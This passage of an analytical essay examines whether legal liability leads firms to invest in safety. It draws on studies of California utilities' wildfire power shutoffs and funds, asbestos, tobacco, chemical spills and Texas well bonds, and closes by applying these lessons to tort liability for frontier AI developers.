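The CPUC approved shutoffs for San Diego Gas & Electric in 2012 but not for PG&E and Edison until 2018. Malloy's comparison of the periods before and after the ruling therefore covers only San Diego Gas & Electric. He combined the company's shutoff reports from 2013 to 2020 with daily weather at each of its circuits, the local networks of lines that supply homes and businesses. He then compared circuits that had some risk of starting a fire with circuits that had almost none. The ruling gave the company a reason to act differently on the riskier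 circuits but not on the others.

The company cut the power on 0.1% of days with elevated fire risk before the ruling and on 4% afterwards. After adjusting for weather and for permanent differences between circuits, Malloy estimated that the ruling raised the likelihood of a shutoff on the riskier circuits by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 9.4). The increase was largest on the highest-risk circuits. The riskier and less risky circuits had not been diverging in the years before the ruling, which makes it less likely that he was measuring an older trend.

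His yearly estimates show a rise in the first year after the ruling, but not how much of it came before the Camp Fire in November 2018. Even separate estimates for the months before the fire would cover few days on which to observe a change, because California's most dangerous winds usually come in autumn.

The evidence from PG&E is no more conclusive. The company first cut power to prevent fires in October 2018, a few weeks before the Camp Fire, so that fire cannot have prompted its decision to start shutoffs. But its customers lost by far the most hours of power in 2019. PG&E's unexplained order to climb the Caribou–Palermo towers came seven months after the ruling, but could equally have been a response to the fires of October 2017.

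### Other explanations for the increase

Several other things changed at about the same time. They did not all affect both companies.

| Other possible cause | San Diego Gas & Electric | PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use shutoffs | Cannot explain the rise, since the company had permission from 2012 | Could explain it, since permission came in 2018 |
| Criminal probation | Cannot explain it, since the company was not on probation | Could explain part of it |
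| Yearly fire prevention plans, which utilities had to file from 2019 | Could explain part of it | Could explain part of it |
| The Camp Fire | Could explain the rise after November 2018 | Could explain much of the rise in 2019 |

Malloy's choice of San Diego Gas & Electric therefore rules out two of the four alternative explanations, but his comparison between circuits does little to rule out the other two. A company alarmed by the Camp Fire, or following a fire prevention plan focused on its most dangerous lines, would also cut the power on its riskiest circuits and leave the safest ones alone, just as a company responding to the ruling would.

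Excessive caution might also explain some of PG&E's shutoffs. In a 2020 study, Abatzoglou and colleagues found that PG&E cut the power more often in 2019 than its published weather criteria implied. Malloy, who cites the study, attributes this to liability. But PG&E was bankrupt, on probation and under intense public criticism at the time, and Abatzoglou and colleagues note that the company's weather model may have differed from theirs.

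### When the wind blew toward expensive property

Malloy's second test deals with these rival causes better. It uses the fact that a fire usually spreads downwind, so the property a power line threatens changes from day to day with the weather.

For each day from 2018 to 2020, he estimated how far the wind could carry a burning ember from the lines in one zip code and which other zip codes lay in its path. He added up what it would cost to replace the buildings there. In one of his examples, three zip codes north of a line were downwind on October 10, 2019, and three to the west were downwind the next day. A fire would have burned different houses on each day, even though the line, its owner and the regulations were the same.

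The test covers all three utilities and about 13,000 pairs of zip codes. It compares each pair with itself on different days, after adjusting for wind speed, temperature, humidity and rain. The Camp Fire or PG&E's probation might have made a company more cautious in general, but neither would make it more cautious specifically on days when the wind blew toward expensive buildings.

Malloy found that the utilities did cut the power more often on those days. A 10% rise in the value of downwind buildings, about $680m for an average zip code, increased the likelihood of a shutoff by 130% of its average level, according to his abstract. The figure in his results section is 100%, and the rounded numbers behind it imply about 80%, with a confidence interval from roughly 20% to 150%. His evidence that utilities respond to the value at risk is stronger than his evidence on the size of the response.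 Even a doubling would mean only about one extra shutoff in 5,000 cases. San Diego Gas & Electric accounted for most of the effect and PG&E for much of the rest.

Fires that could leave a utility with a bigger bill usually also threaten more harm, so even a manager who cared only about protecting people would be more willing to cut the power when the wind blew toward a town than toward empty hills. Malloy partly addresses this problem by using average building value, which depends less on how many people live nearby. Shutoffs were still more common where the average was higher, and adjusting for population did not change his main result. This suggests that utilities were considering money as well as lives. It does not show that the 2017 ruling made them do so, because the test has no data from before the ruling. A utility that expected its customers to pay for fire damage might also have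 protected expensive neighbourhoods, since their residents may complain more effectively.

Shutoffs became more common as the value of downwind buildings rose to about $10bn, and less common above that. Malloy connects the decline with the judgment-proof problem, but limited assets alone should make shutoffs level off rather than fall. The zip codes with the most valuable buildings may also differ in other ways, such as being more urban and less likely to burn. The decline is therefore weak evidence that the utilities were judgment-proof.

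### What shutoffs cost customers

A utility that cuts the power loses some revenue, but its customers lose much more. They may have to throw away food, close a business or do without medical equipment. The utility has little financial reason to consider these losses, so making it pay for fire damage can lead it to cut the power too often.

In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 1,000 households each use 20 kilowatt-hours a day. Cutting off their power for a day costs the utility $4,400 in revenue at 22 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the households value electricity at $1.90 per kilowatt-hour, together they lose $38,000. Leaving the power on carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100m fire, an expected loss of $10,000.

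If customers would cover 80% of the fire damage, the shareholders' expected loss is $2,000, and the utility leaves the power on. If shareholders would pay for all of it, the utility shuts off the power, giving up $4,400 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. The shutoff then makes sense for the company but costs households almost four times the fire damage it prevents. This is an example of what Garber called overdeterrence, and it happens because the company pays for all of the fire damage but only part of the cost of the shutoff.

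Malloy estimates that the increase in shutoffs after the ruling left San Diego Gas & Electric and its customers worse off by between $17m and $7bn, after counting the fire damage avoided. The lower figure is based on electricity's retail price of 22 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the upper on $76.11, the highest value for households in the research he draws on. The range is too wide to show how serious the loss was, but he found a loss on nearly every circuit even at the lower value. On average, the shutoffs would break even only if customers valued electricity at about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the lowest estimate of its value to Edison's household customers was $1.90.

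The true loss may have been smaller, because the calculation counts the cost of replacing buildings but not deaths, injuries or smoke, and it assumes that a family would be as happy with the money to replace its home as with the home itself. But the loss may also have been larger, because shutoffs rose most in areas where the largest share of customers relied on electricity for medical needs or life support, and an average value of electricity probably understates what those customers lost.

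Malloy also suggests that shutoffs displaced other precautions, such as trimming trees and replacing old equipment. In his model, a utility decides each period whether to supply electricity. If it does, it invests in safer equipment until another dollar of investment no longer saves a dollar in expected damages and allowed revenue. If it cuts the power, no fire can start and the investment prevents nothing, so more shutoffs mean less investment.

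This result depends heavily on the model having only one circuit, with power either on or off. A real utility cuts the power on a few days a year and still needs safe lines on the rest. Malloy acknowledges that shutoffs and maintenance might complement each other in practice, and he did not measure maintenance. The three utilities' total spending on fire prevention reached $9bn a year by the mid-2020s, almost double the 2020 figure, according to Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*. Shutoffs may have kept that spending from rising faster, but they did not replace it.

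### Which precautions were worth the money

Warner and colleagues compared several precautions that PG&E adopted after its bankruptcy. They focused on fires that start when vegetation touches a local power line, which accounted for 98% of the area burned by fires from PG&E's local network between 2015 and 2023. These fires do not include the Camp Fire.

The researchers first trained a statistical model on fires from 2015 to 2019 to predict how likely each circuit was to start a fire on a given day without the new precautions. This let them compare circuits with similar predicted risk but different precautions. The comparison was easier because PG&E had failed to prioritize its most dangerous circuits when it cleared trees, so the researchers could find uncleared circuits that were as dangerous as the cleared ones.

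| Precaution | Reduction in fires started by vegetation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings, which cut the power almost instantly when something touches a line | 82% on high-risk days (confidence interval 67% to 90%) | Low equipment costs, plus unplanned outages |
| Enhanced tree clearing, to 12 feet from the line | 48% on high-risk days (3% to 73%) | Repeated clearing as vegetation grows back |
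| Burying the line | Close to 100%, by assumption | $4.3m a mile in 2020, with a projected fall to $2.8m in 2026 |
| Planned shutoffs | Close to 100% while the power is off, by assumption | Long outages for customers |

Fast-trip settings cost far less per building saved than clearing trees or burying lines, even after Warner and colleagues counted the cost of the extra outages. They estimate that without PG&E's precautions there would have been 4.5 times as many fires from vegetation in high-risk areas in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings accounted for about 80% of the reduction. The researchers did not estimate the effect of insulating wires, because PG&E had not yet insulated enough of them.

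Each precaution also changes the value of the others. If fast-trip settings already prevent 82% of the fires on a line, burying it can prevent only the remaining 18%, so burial costs more than five times as much per fire prevented as it would without them. Burying lines has other benefits, such as fewer outages in storms, but PG&E's plan to bury 10,000 miles, about 40% of its local lines in high-risk areas, could cost customers up to $60bn.

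One reason for a utility to prefer burying power lines is that it earns a regulated profit on capital investment. That profit had also given PG&E a reason to replace towers instead of inspecting them. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent fires, but the company can still profit by choosing an expensive way to do so.

Despite years of strict liability, PG&E adopted its most cost-effective precaution, fast-trip settings, only after its bankruptcy. It tried them on about half of its high-risk area in 2021 and on all of it in 2022. The settings make existing protective equipment more sensitive, so the company could probably have tried them earlier.

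### The 2019 wildfire fund

In July 2019, less than two years after the San Diego decision, California moved much of the risk away from shareholders again. PG&E was bankrupt, and lawmakers feared that another fire could bankrupt Edison or San Diego Gas & Electric. Assembly Bill 1054 (AB 1054) created a fund of about $21bn to pay fire claims, half from the utilities' shareholders and half from a charge on customers.

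Under the law, a utility and its insurers pay at least the first $1bn of claims in a year, and the fund pays the rest. The CPUC then decides whether the utility acted prudently. The utility owes the fund nothing if it did; otherwise its shareholders must repay the fund, with repayments over any three years capped at 20% of the equity invested in the company's transmission and distribution network.

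The limit applies only if the utility holds a safety certificate, which it has to renew every year. To get one, it needs an approved fire prevention plan, a board safety committee, and executive pay that depends partly on safety. The limit also does not apply if the utility showed conscious or wilful disregard for the safety of others.

A certificate also changes the burden of proof. The CPUC must presume that a utility with a certificate acted prudently unless someone raises serious doubt about its conduct. San Diego Gas & Electric lost in 2017 largely because it had to prove its own prudence and could not. FERC had applied a similar presumption when it allowed the same company to recover its costs.

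For a certified utility with $20bn of equity in its network, the limit would be $4bn. If its carelessness causes a $15bn fire, the company and its insurers pay $1bn and the fund pays $14bn. Shareholders repay $4bn of that with a certificate and all $14bn without one, so the certificate saves them $10bn. But with a certificate, a precaution that reduced the damage to $8bn would save them nothing, because they would still reach the limit. The cap weakens the incentive to contain a large fire, as limited assets do.

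The law replaces some of that lost incentive by giving utilities a strong reason to keep the certificate. The effect on safety depends on what the state requires of companies that hold it. Officials can easily check whether a company has a plan and a safety committee, but a good plan, like PG&E's inspection manual, may show little about what inspectors do.

Some evidence suggests that a liability cap did not stop utilities from taking precautions. PG&E introduced fast-trip settings after the law took effect, and the large reductions in fires that Warner and colleagues measured came in 2022 and 2023. The law may not have caused these reductions, because state oversight had also become stricter and PG&E had just been through a bankruptcy. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that only unlimited liability makes a utility careful.

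The fund also makes Malloy's wind test harder to interpret. He measured potential liability by the full cost of replacing downwind buildings, but about half of his study period came after AB 1054, when shareholders of a utility in the fund could no longer expect to pay the full cost of a very large fire. If utilities kept responding to the value of property at risk, they may have been worried about losing the certificate or about the damage itself, as well as about what they would have to pay.

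### The Eaton Fire and later laws

The Eaton Fire was the first severe test of the fund. It started on January 7, 2025, in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. Suspicion soon fell on Southern California Edison, which had a safety certificate. A leading theory is that a transmission line out of service for decades briefly became live and sparked.

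If that theory is right, both this fire and the Camp Fire began with old transmission equipment in a windy canyon. Edison had cut power to some smaller lines in the area that day but left the large transmission lines in the canyon running, much as PG&E's shutoff policy had excluded its highest-voltage lines in 2018. Despite years of approved plans and certificates, Edison had not removed a line it no longer used.

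The fund worked better as a source of compensation. Edison did not have to file for bankruptcy in the months after the fire, as PG&E had done in 2019, and a large pool of money backed victims' claims. But one fire threatened to use up most of a fund that was supposed to protect three companies for years. Unlike with risk-priced insurance, a company did not have to pay more as its lines became more dangerous, because the 2019 law had fixed each utility's share of the contributions in advance.

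California responded in September 2025 with Senate Bill 254, which provided for up to $18bn more, again half from shareholders and half from customers. The law also barred the utilities from earning a shareholders' return on $6bn of fire-prevention spending, in addition to the $5bn already covered by AB 1054. These limits on returns reduce the utilities' incentive to choose the most expensive precaution, but only for part of their spending.

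Other western states have started to protect utilities from fire costs. Utah passed a law in 2024 that limits some fire damages and lets its largest utility build up a fund from customer charges. Idaho and Montana followed in 2025 with laws that presume a utility acted reasonably if it followed an approved fire prevention plan. It is too early to know whether these laws will lead to more or fewer fires.

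Their effect will depend heavily on what the plans cover. A utility that can protect itself by following a plan has a strong reason to do what the plan requires, but less reason to look for dangers the plan leaves out. Edison's disused line may have been one such danger. A regulator can add such lines to the next plan, but it usually has to learn about the danger first, and the utility is much better placed to find it.

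## What the cases share and what studies with comparison groups add

The 2017 San Diego ruling changed what shareholders could expect to pay without changing the law on liability. None of the other cases separates these two factors as clearly, but comparing the cases shows where the incentive to take care broke down.

| | Asbestos makers to 1973 | Hazardous firms after *Borel* | Cigarette makers | PG&E before the Camp Fire | California utilities after the 2017 ruling |
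|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm knew | Dust was making factory workers ill; the danger to users was less certain | Which substances caused cancer | Tar caused tumours in mice, and smokers were dying of lung cancer | Its lines could start fires; it did not know the state of its hooks | Which lines were riskiest, and that shareholders might have to pay |
| Delay before payment | 10 to 40 years | Decades for new exposure, none for Manville's old claims | Decades of smoking, then years in court | About two years | Up to a few years |
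| Chance of being made to pay | Very low until the late 1960s | High for Manville, uncertain for others | Close to zero until the 1990s | Close to certain for burned property | Close to certain for burned property |
| Who finally paid | Mostly the workers themselves; later also insurers and shareholders | Manville's shareholders, its insurers and underpaid victims | Mostly later smokers, through higher prices | Insurers, shareholders and underpaid victims | Shareholders, then a fund that customers half financed |
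| Safety investment before | Some dust control, few warnings | Not measured | Liggett's and Reynolds's safer designs, both abandoned | More capital spending, thinner inspections | San Diego shutoffs on 0.1% of risky days |
| Safety investment after | Warnings from 1964; asbestos use fell in the 1980s | Not measured | Little change to ordinary cigarettes except through regulation | Closer inspections, tree clearing, fast-trip settings | San Diego shutoffs on 4% of risky days |
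| Main response other than safety | Suppressing research and settling quietly | Contracting out, buying other businesses, bankruptcy | Exhausting plaintiffs in court | Relying on insurance and cost recovery | Challenging the ruling |

Manville and PG&E each appear in two columns, so these are fewer than five independent cases.

Apart from workers' compensation and the 2019 wildfire fund, the law did not cap what these companies could owe. Yet before the disaster or the big judgments, the asbestos makers, the cigarette makers and PG&E all had reason to expect that their shareholders would pay for only a small part of the harm. The asbestos makers could expect few workers to sue, the cigarette makers could expect to win in court, and PG&E could expect its insurers and customers to cover most of the costs. All three invested something in safety, but usually for other reasons as well, such as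 sales or a government order.

### Slow diseases and fast fires

Clarence Borel began installing insulation in 1936, and the appeals court upheld the award to his family 37 years later. At a discount rate of 8%, a dollar due in 37 years is worth about six cents today. PG&E filed for bankruptcy less than three months after the Camp Fire. It agreed to fund a trust for the victims and left bankruptcy within twenty months of the fire. At the same discount rate, a dollar due in two years is worth 86 cents today.

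Delay also makes it less likely that a company will have to pay at all, because evidence of what caused a disease disappears over the years. A power line that starts a fire leaves physical evidence that investigators can usually find within months.

The companies' other responses differed for the same reason. A company that expects claims in thirty years has time to suppress research or move its dangerous work elsewhere. A utility that has just burned down a town can do neither, so it has to rely on protection it arranged earlier, such as insurance, or ask the regulator and the legislature for help.

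Cigarettes don't fit this contrast neatly. By the mid-1950s, people who had started smoking decades earlier were dying every year, so an established company faced possible claims immediately, and discounting did little to reduce their present value. The company's success in court protected it, which suggests that the chance of having to pay mattered more to cigarette makers than the delay.

Having to pay soon after a fire did not make PG&E careful either. A power line could run for a century without starting a serious fire, so PG&E's managers could overlook the danger in a way that asbestos makers, who had sick workers in their own factories, could not.

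### The firms that never had a disaster

All of these companies are well documented because something went badly wrong. If liability led another utility to replace its worn hooks in 1990, there was no fire or prosecutor's report, and nobody had a reason to write about it.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose liability makes 90 of 100 utilities careful, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic fire each year, and leaves ten careless, each with a 1 in 50 chance. Over twenty years, the careless companies would together have an average of four catastrophic fires, and the careful ones fewer than two. Someone who studied only the fires would find mostly careless companies and might conclude that liability doesn't work, even though it had made 90 of the 100 utilities careful.

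The documents have a similar bias. Lawyers for victims and governments found many of the memoranda that historians now rely on while looking for damaging evidence. The lawyers would have had little use for an engineer's routine approval of a new ventilation system.

The problem is less serious for asbestos and tobacco than for PG&E. None of the manufacturers in *Borel* had tested its products' effect on insulation workers, so the case against the industry doesn't depend on picking its worst member. But asbestos and tobacco are famous because they did so much harm, and industries that dealt with a similar hazard early have attracted less attention. Monsanto's showers and clean clothes for workers around asbestos came to light only because a retired employee testified about them decades later.

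Case studies can therefore show that uncapped liability sometimes fails, and how. They are a poor guide to how often it fails.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would start with firms chosen regardless of whether they later had a disaster. For some of them, the amount they could expect to pay would change for a reason unrelated to how dangerous they were, while for similar firms it would not. Regulation and public knowledge of the hazard would have to change equally for both groups. The researcher would then compare the two groups' safety investment, or at least their accidents.

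The British cigarette makers fail as a comparison group because the largest of them owned an American company. Malloy's study of shutoffs comes closer to a valid comparison, but its test of the 2017 ruling covers only one utility. Gormley and Matsa studied thousands of firms and had a good comparison group, but they did not measure safety.

Catastrophes are especially hard to study this way because they are rare. Suppose a researcher followed two groups of 1,000 firms for ten years, and each firm's annual risk of a disaster was 1 in 1,000 in the first group and half that in the second. She would expect ten disasters in the first group and five in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Researchers have therefore mostly studied more common harms, such as chemical spills and routine pollution.

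### Strict liability and chemical spills

In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up the country's most contaminated sites whether or not they were careless, a standard called strict liability. States then passed similar laws for less serious sites, but some required proof of negligence. In 1987, 27 states had strict liability, and by 1995, 40 did. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) used these differences to study accidental releases of pollution.

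Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability made releases both less frequent and less severe, after accounting for which states adopted it. In the 1999 version of the paper, they report that states with strict liability had more spills than other states with similar industries, and continued to have more after adopting it. But states with more serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison partly measures the problem that led to the law. They therefore modelled each state's choice of rule first and then estimated the rule's effect.

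The effect varied with firm size. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Large companies may have left risky work to small ones that could not pay for an accident, as Ringleb and Wiggins had argued. Small firms may also have specialized in such work on their own.

Alberini and Austin give an example of how this can happen. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped nearby traffic. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8m, but the company was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

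The study's main weakness is that the benefit of strict liability disappears without the model of the states' choices. The data also count spills by state, so they cannot show whether the small firms caused the additional spills. Alberini and Austin had no figures on what firms spent on care. Because the federal law applied everywhere throughout the period, they measured the effect of adding further strict liability to a system that already had some.

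### When parent companies stopped being liable

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studied a change in the opposite direction. A Superfund cleanup costs $43m on average, which can be more than a subsidiary owns. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the government could make the parent company pay the rest. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while others usually did so only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. That year, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent was now liable only if it had run the polluting site itself or had abused the corporate form.

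For a subsidiary with $10m of assets, the ruling could make a large difference. Suppose a new process would reduce the chance of a $43m cleanup by ten percentage points. The process would be worth $4.3m to a parent that had to pay the whole bill, but only $1m to one that could lose no more than the subsidiary's $10m.

The ruling changed the law in regions with about half the plants in the study and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants that belonged to the same parent and released the same chemicals, such as one in California, where parents gained protection, and one in Texas, where they already had it. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003.

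In the five years after the ruling, releases of toxic chemicals into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The increase was about 17% at plants with publicly traded parents. Releases of chemicals known to harm people rose about as much as releases of the rest. In the same regions, plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a local economic boom or a change in public attitudes probably wasn't responsible.

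Akey and Appel also looked for the cause, which is the part of their study most relevant to safety investment. The affected plants did not increase production or employment, but they became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by modifying equipment or production processes. Such changes had appeared in only about 5% of the yearly records for each chemical at each plant, so the fall was less than one percentage point. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, did not decline.

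This is good evidence that some companies had been spending money on prevention because they expected to pay for cleanups, and that they spent less once they no longer expected to. The evidence has limits. Plants report their own emissions, although the EPA audits them and can fine those that report falsely. Nearly 85% of the records show no release into the ground, so the result depends on a minority of plants. The EPA may also have become less interested in pursuing subsidiaries close to insolvency, in which case weaker enforcement explains part of the increase. Finally, managers decide what to do with ordinary waste every year, so they may think about it much more carefully than about an accident that none of them has seen.

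A later study by Lee and Bansal, summarized by the Strategic Management Society, linked each additional layer of subsidiaries in a chemical company to 39% more toxic emissions. This association may not be causal, because companies may put their dirtiest plants in their most distant subsidiaries.

### When Texas drillers had to prove they could pay

An oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater if its operator does not plug it when production ends. Many Texas wells belonged to small companies that could close and leave the state with an unplugged well, known as an orphan well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or similar guarantee, so that the guarantor would pay if the operator could not. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) examined the law's effects.

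The law made drillers more likely to pay what they already owed, without making them liable for anything new. It also brought in risk-priced insurance, with premiums based on a driller's finances and safety record, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains.

Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose a later deadline. This let Boomhower compare companies that already had a bond with similar ones that did not yet need one. The *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives most of the figures below.

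| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of companies leaving the industry in a year | From 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of companies leaving the industry in a year | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Orphan wells left by departing companies | From about 16 a month to about 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | About 23% lower |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per drilling rig | 69% lower, or 51% measured against Louisiana |

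Small companies that stayed in business also produced about 5% less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Part of the improvement therefore came from a change in who was drilling, and the figures do not show how much more each surviving company spent on safety. This may not matter much to the public, since a company that could stay in business only by leaving its cleanup costs to the state arguably should have closed.

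The evidence on blowouts is weaker than that on departures. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he compared statewide totals before and after June 2001, when the law passed but nobody yet had to comply. Louisiana had no such law and is a reasonable comparison, though its industry is smaller and has a different mix of companies. Other Texas rule changes at the time were mostly procedural and probably explain little.

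The bonds were also too small. Texas bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with actual plugging costs in 13 states and found that in 11 of them the bonds were too low to plug the average orphan well. Such small bonds still had large effects, which suggests that screening by insurers mattered as well as the money. Before the Texas law, Boyd (1996) had argued in *Banking on "Green Money"* that insurers have a reason to refuse the worst operators when their own capital is at risk.

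Small bonds leave room for companies to avoid liability in a familiar way, by selling the asset to a company less able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American companies often sell wells that no longer earn much, and that these wells are especially likely to go to companies with lower revenue. The new owners produce similar amounts but are less likely to plug the wells. Some buyers may have a legitimate reason to take over old wells, because they can run them more cheaply, but that would not explain why they plug fewer of them.

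### Liability and product research

Pollution studies provide little evidence on whether liability leads companies to develop safer products, which was the central question for cigarettes. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research spending and more new products. At very high levels, the relationship reversed. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over defective designs.

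The reversal is consistent with Liggett's decision to drop its palladium cigarette after its lawyer warned of "infinite liability". But Liggett was paying smokers nothing at the time, so it would have counted as a company with low liability costs. It was worried about possible future payments, which no average of past costs would have captured.

Reverse causation could also explain part of the study's pattern, because companies that introduce many new products may attract more lawsuits as a result. And a larger research budget is not necessarily a safety investment, because it can pay for a faster or cheaper product as easily as for a safer one.

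### Other reasons for weak precaution

Low expected payments explain much of what the asbestos makers did, but weak precaution can have other causes, and one of them probably explains PG&E's behavior better.

Sometimes the precaution did not exist or was not worth its cost. This is most plausible for cigarettes, given the chemistry of smoke. It is much less plausible for asbestos and PG&E, because companies needed no new technology to print a warning or send an inspector up a tower.

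Regulation can also weaken precaution, as the official limit on asbestos dust and PG&E's federal rates may have done. It is also the main alternative to liability as an explanation for later improvements, including the utilities' fire prevention plans and self-extinguishing cigarettes. It explains the results on parent companies less well, because the main federal rules on handling toxic waste applied equally to both groups of plants.

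Bad management fits PG&E best, given how it scored wildfire risk and its confusion over who looked after the hooks. Boyd notes that people routinely underestimate the chance of rare events, so higher damages may accomplish little. A well-informed insurer could help by charging for the risk managers overlooked. But Boyd adds that managers who underestimate a risk will tend to think the premium is too high, and may not buy cover unless the law requires it.

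The effect of managers' short horizons is harder to separate from that of liability, because short horizons matter most when payment is far away or unlikely. If a power line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophic fire each year, a manager who expects to run it for five years has about a 0.5% chance of being in charge when one happens. But the savings from fewer inspections appear in his budget every year. At PG&E, supervisors' bonuses depended partly on staying within budget.

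Akey and Appel found some support for this explanation. The legal protection increased pollution mainly at companies whose executives' pay gave them the most to gain from a volatile share price. The increase was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, which may have needed the cash for more urgent bills.

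## How far AI developers resemble these firms

Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, is for now the main American law on serious injuries caused by AI. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it applies by default to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because lawmakers have passed little regulation of how they build and release models. No statute sets a general cap on what these developers could owe. Their formal legal position resembles that of the asbestos makers, but what they can expect to pay may be very different.

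### What a developer has to lose

In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors at a valuation of about $1.4tn. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) offers two benchmarks for the damage an AI system might help cause. Hurricane Katrina cost an estimated $125bn, a possible guide to the damage from an attack on infrastructure. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16tn, and someone might use AI to release a worse virus.

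The table shows the annual value of a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of each disaster by 0.1 percentage points, assuming the developer would certainly have to pay.

| Who bears the loss | $125bn disaster | $16tn disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $125m | $16bn |
| A developer worth $1.4tn | $125m | $1.4bn |
| A developer worth $10bn | $10m | $10m |

At that valuation, OpenAI would have the full incentive to prevent a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, but less than a tenth of the full incentive to prevent a pandemic.

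Market value overstates what victims could collect, because it depends on future profits that investors would no longer expect after a catastrophe. It is still the right starting point for estimating deterrence, because it is what shareholders could lose. But they would lose much of it even if nobody sued, as customers left and governments intervened, so liability adds only the loss of whatever value would have remained.

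Laboratories inside large technology groups have more money to draw on. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, and Meta, which develops its own models, both have profitable advertising businesses. But a group worth $4tn could pay only a quarter of a $16tn loss. Under *Bestfoods*, a group might also protect its other businesses by keeping the laboratory in a separate subsidiary, provided the parent takes no part in the harmful conduct. Plaintiffs are already looking for evidence that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, took part in such conduct. In a December 2025 complaint that Ramakrishnan cites, First County Bank alleged that Microsoft had approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o model through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short.

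For the worst disasters, a developer's size hardly matters. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts to enforce a judgment. He expects that even if the courts survived, damages for a million deaths would bankrupt the developer.

### Would negligence work better?

Like Summers and Shavell, Ramakrishnan thinks negligence deals with the judgment-proof problem better than strict liability does. In one of his examples, a developer that has $5bn of assets and could cause a $200bn catastrophe chooses between three safety programmes. The last two columns show the cost of each programme plus the remaining expected loss.

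| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to the developer under strict liability | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4bn |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2.01bn |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1.05bn |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $0.4bn |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if a court would accept that as reasonable care, because it could pay $50m and owe nothing more. If the court demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would buy the basic one and risk losing everything, because the expected cost is $60m instead of $200m. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes, but on his own figures the incentive is too weak to make it adopt the comprehensive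 one.

A developer able to pay the full $200bn would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule. For a company worth over $1tn, the choice of rule therefore matters mainly for losses in the trillions, at least as far as insolvency is concerned.

Liability could also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing a ruinous claim might rush out a risky new model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Its shareholders would have little left to lose if the release went wrong too. The firms near bankruptcy in Gormley and Matsa's study of carcinogens responded more cautiously by buying businesses that generated cash. But they had years before the claims arrived, and they were not racing to build a technology that might make them dominant.

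### The chance of having to pay

Lawyers disagree about how much negligence law covers. Weil argues that a developer which runs the standard tests before releasing a model is unlikely to be liable if someone bypasses the model's safeguards to run a huge scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. He compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

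Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it careless to release a dangerous product at all, as they have with drugs too harmful for anyone to take. In the suits he examined over dangerous model behaviour, developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Following standard practice is not a complete defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner careless for not having a working radio, although most tugboats went without one. Ramakrishnan is probably right about what courts can do, but he concedes that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury, so a developer cannot be sure in advance how a court will rule.

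Liability is even less certain when criminals use a model to cause harm. A developer is generally not liable for misuse it could not have foreseen. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that developers' own warnings about misuse make it harder for them to claim they could not have foreseen it. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and each state has its own tort law.

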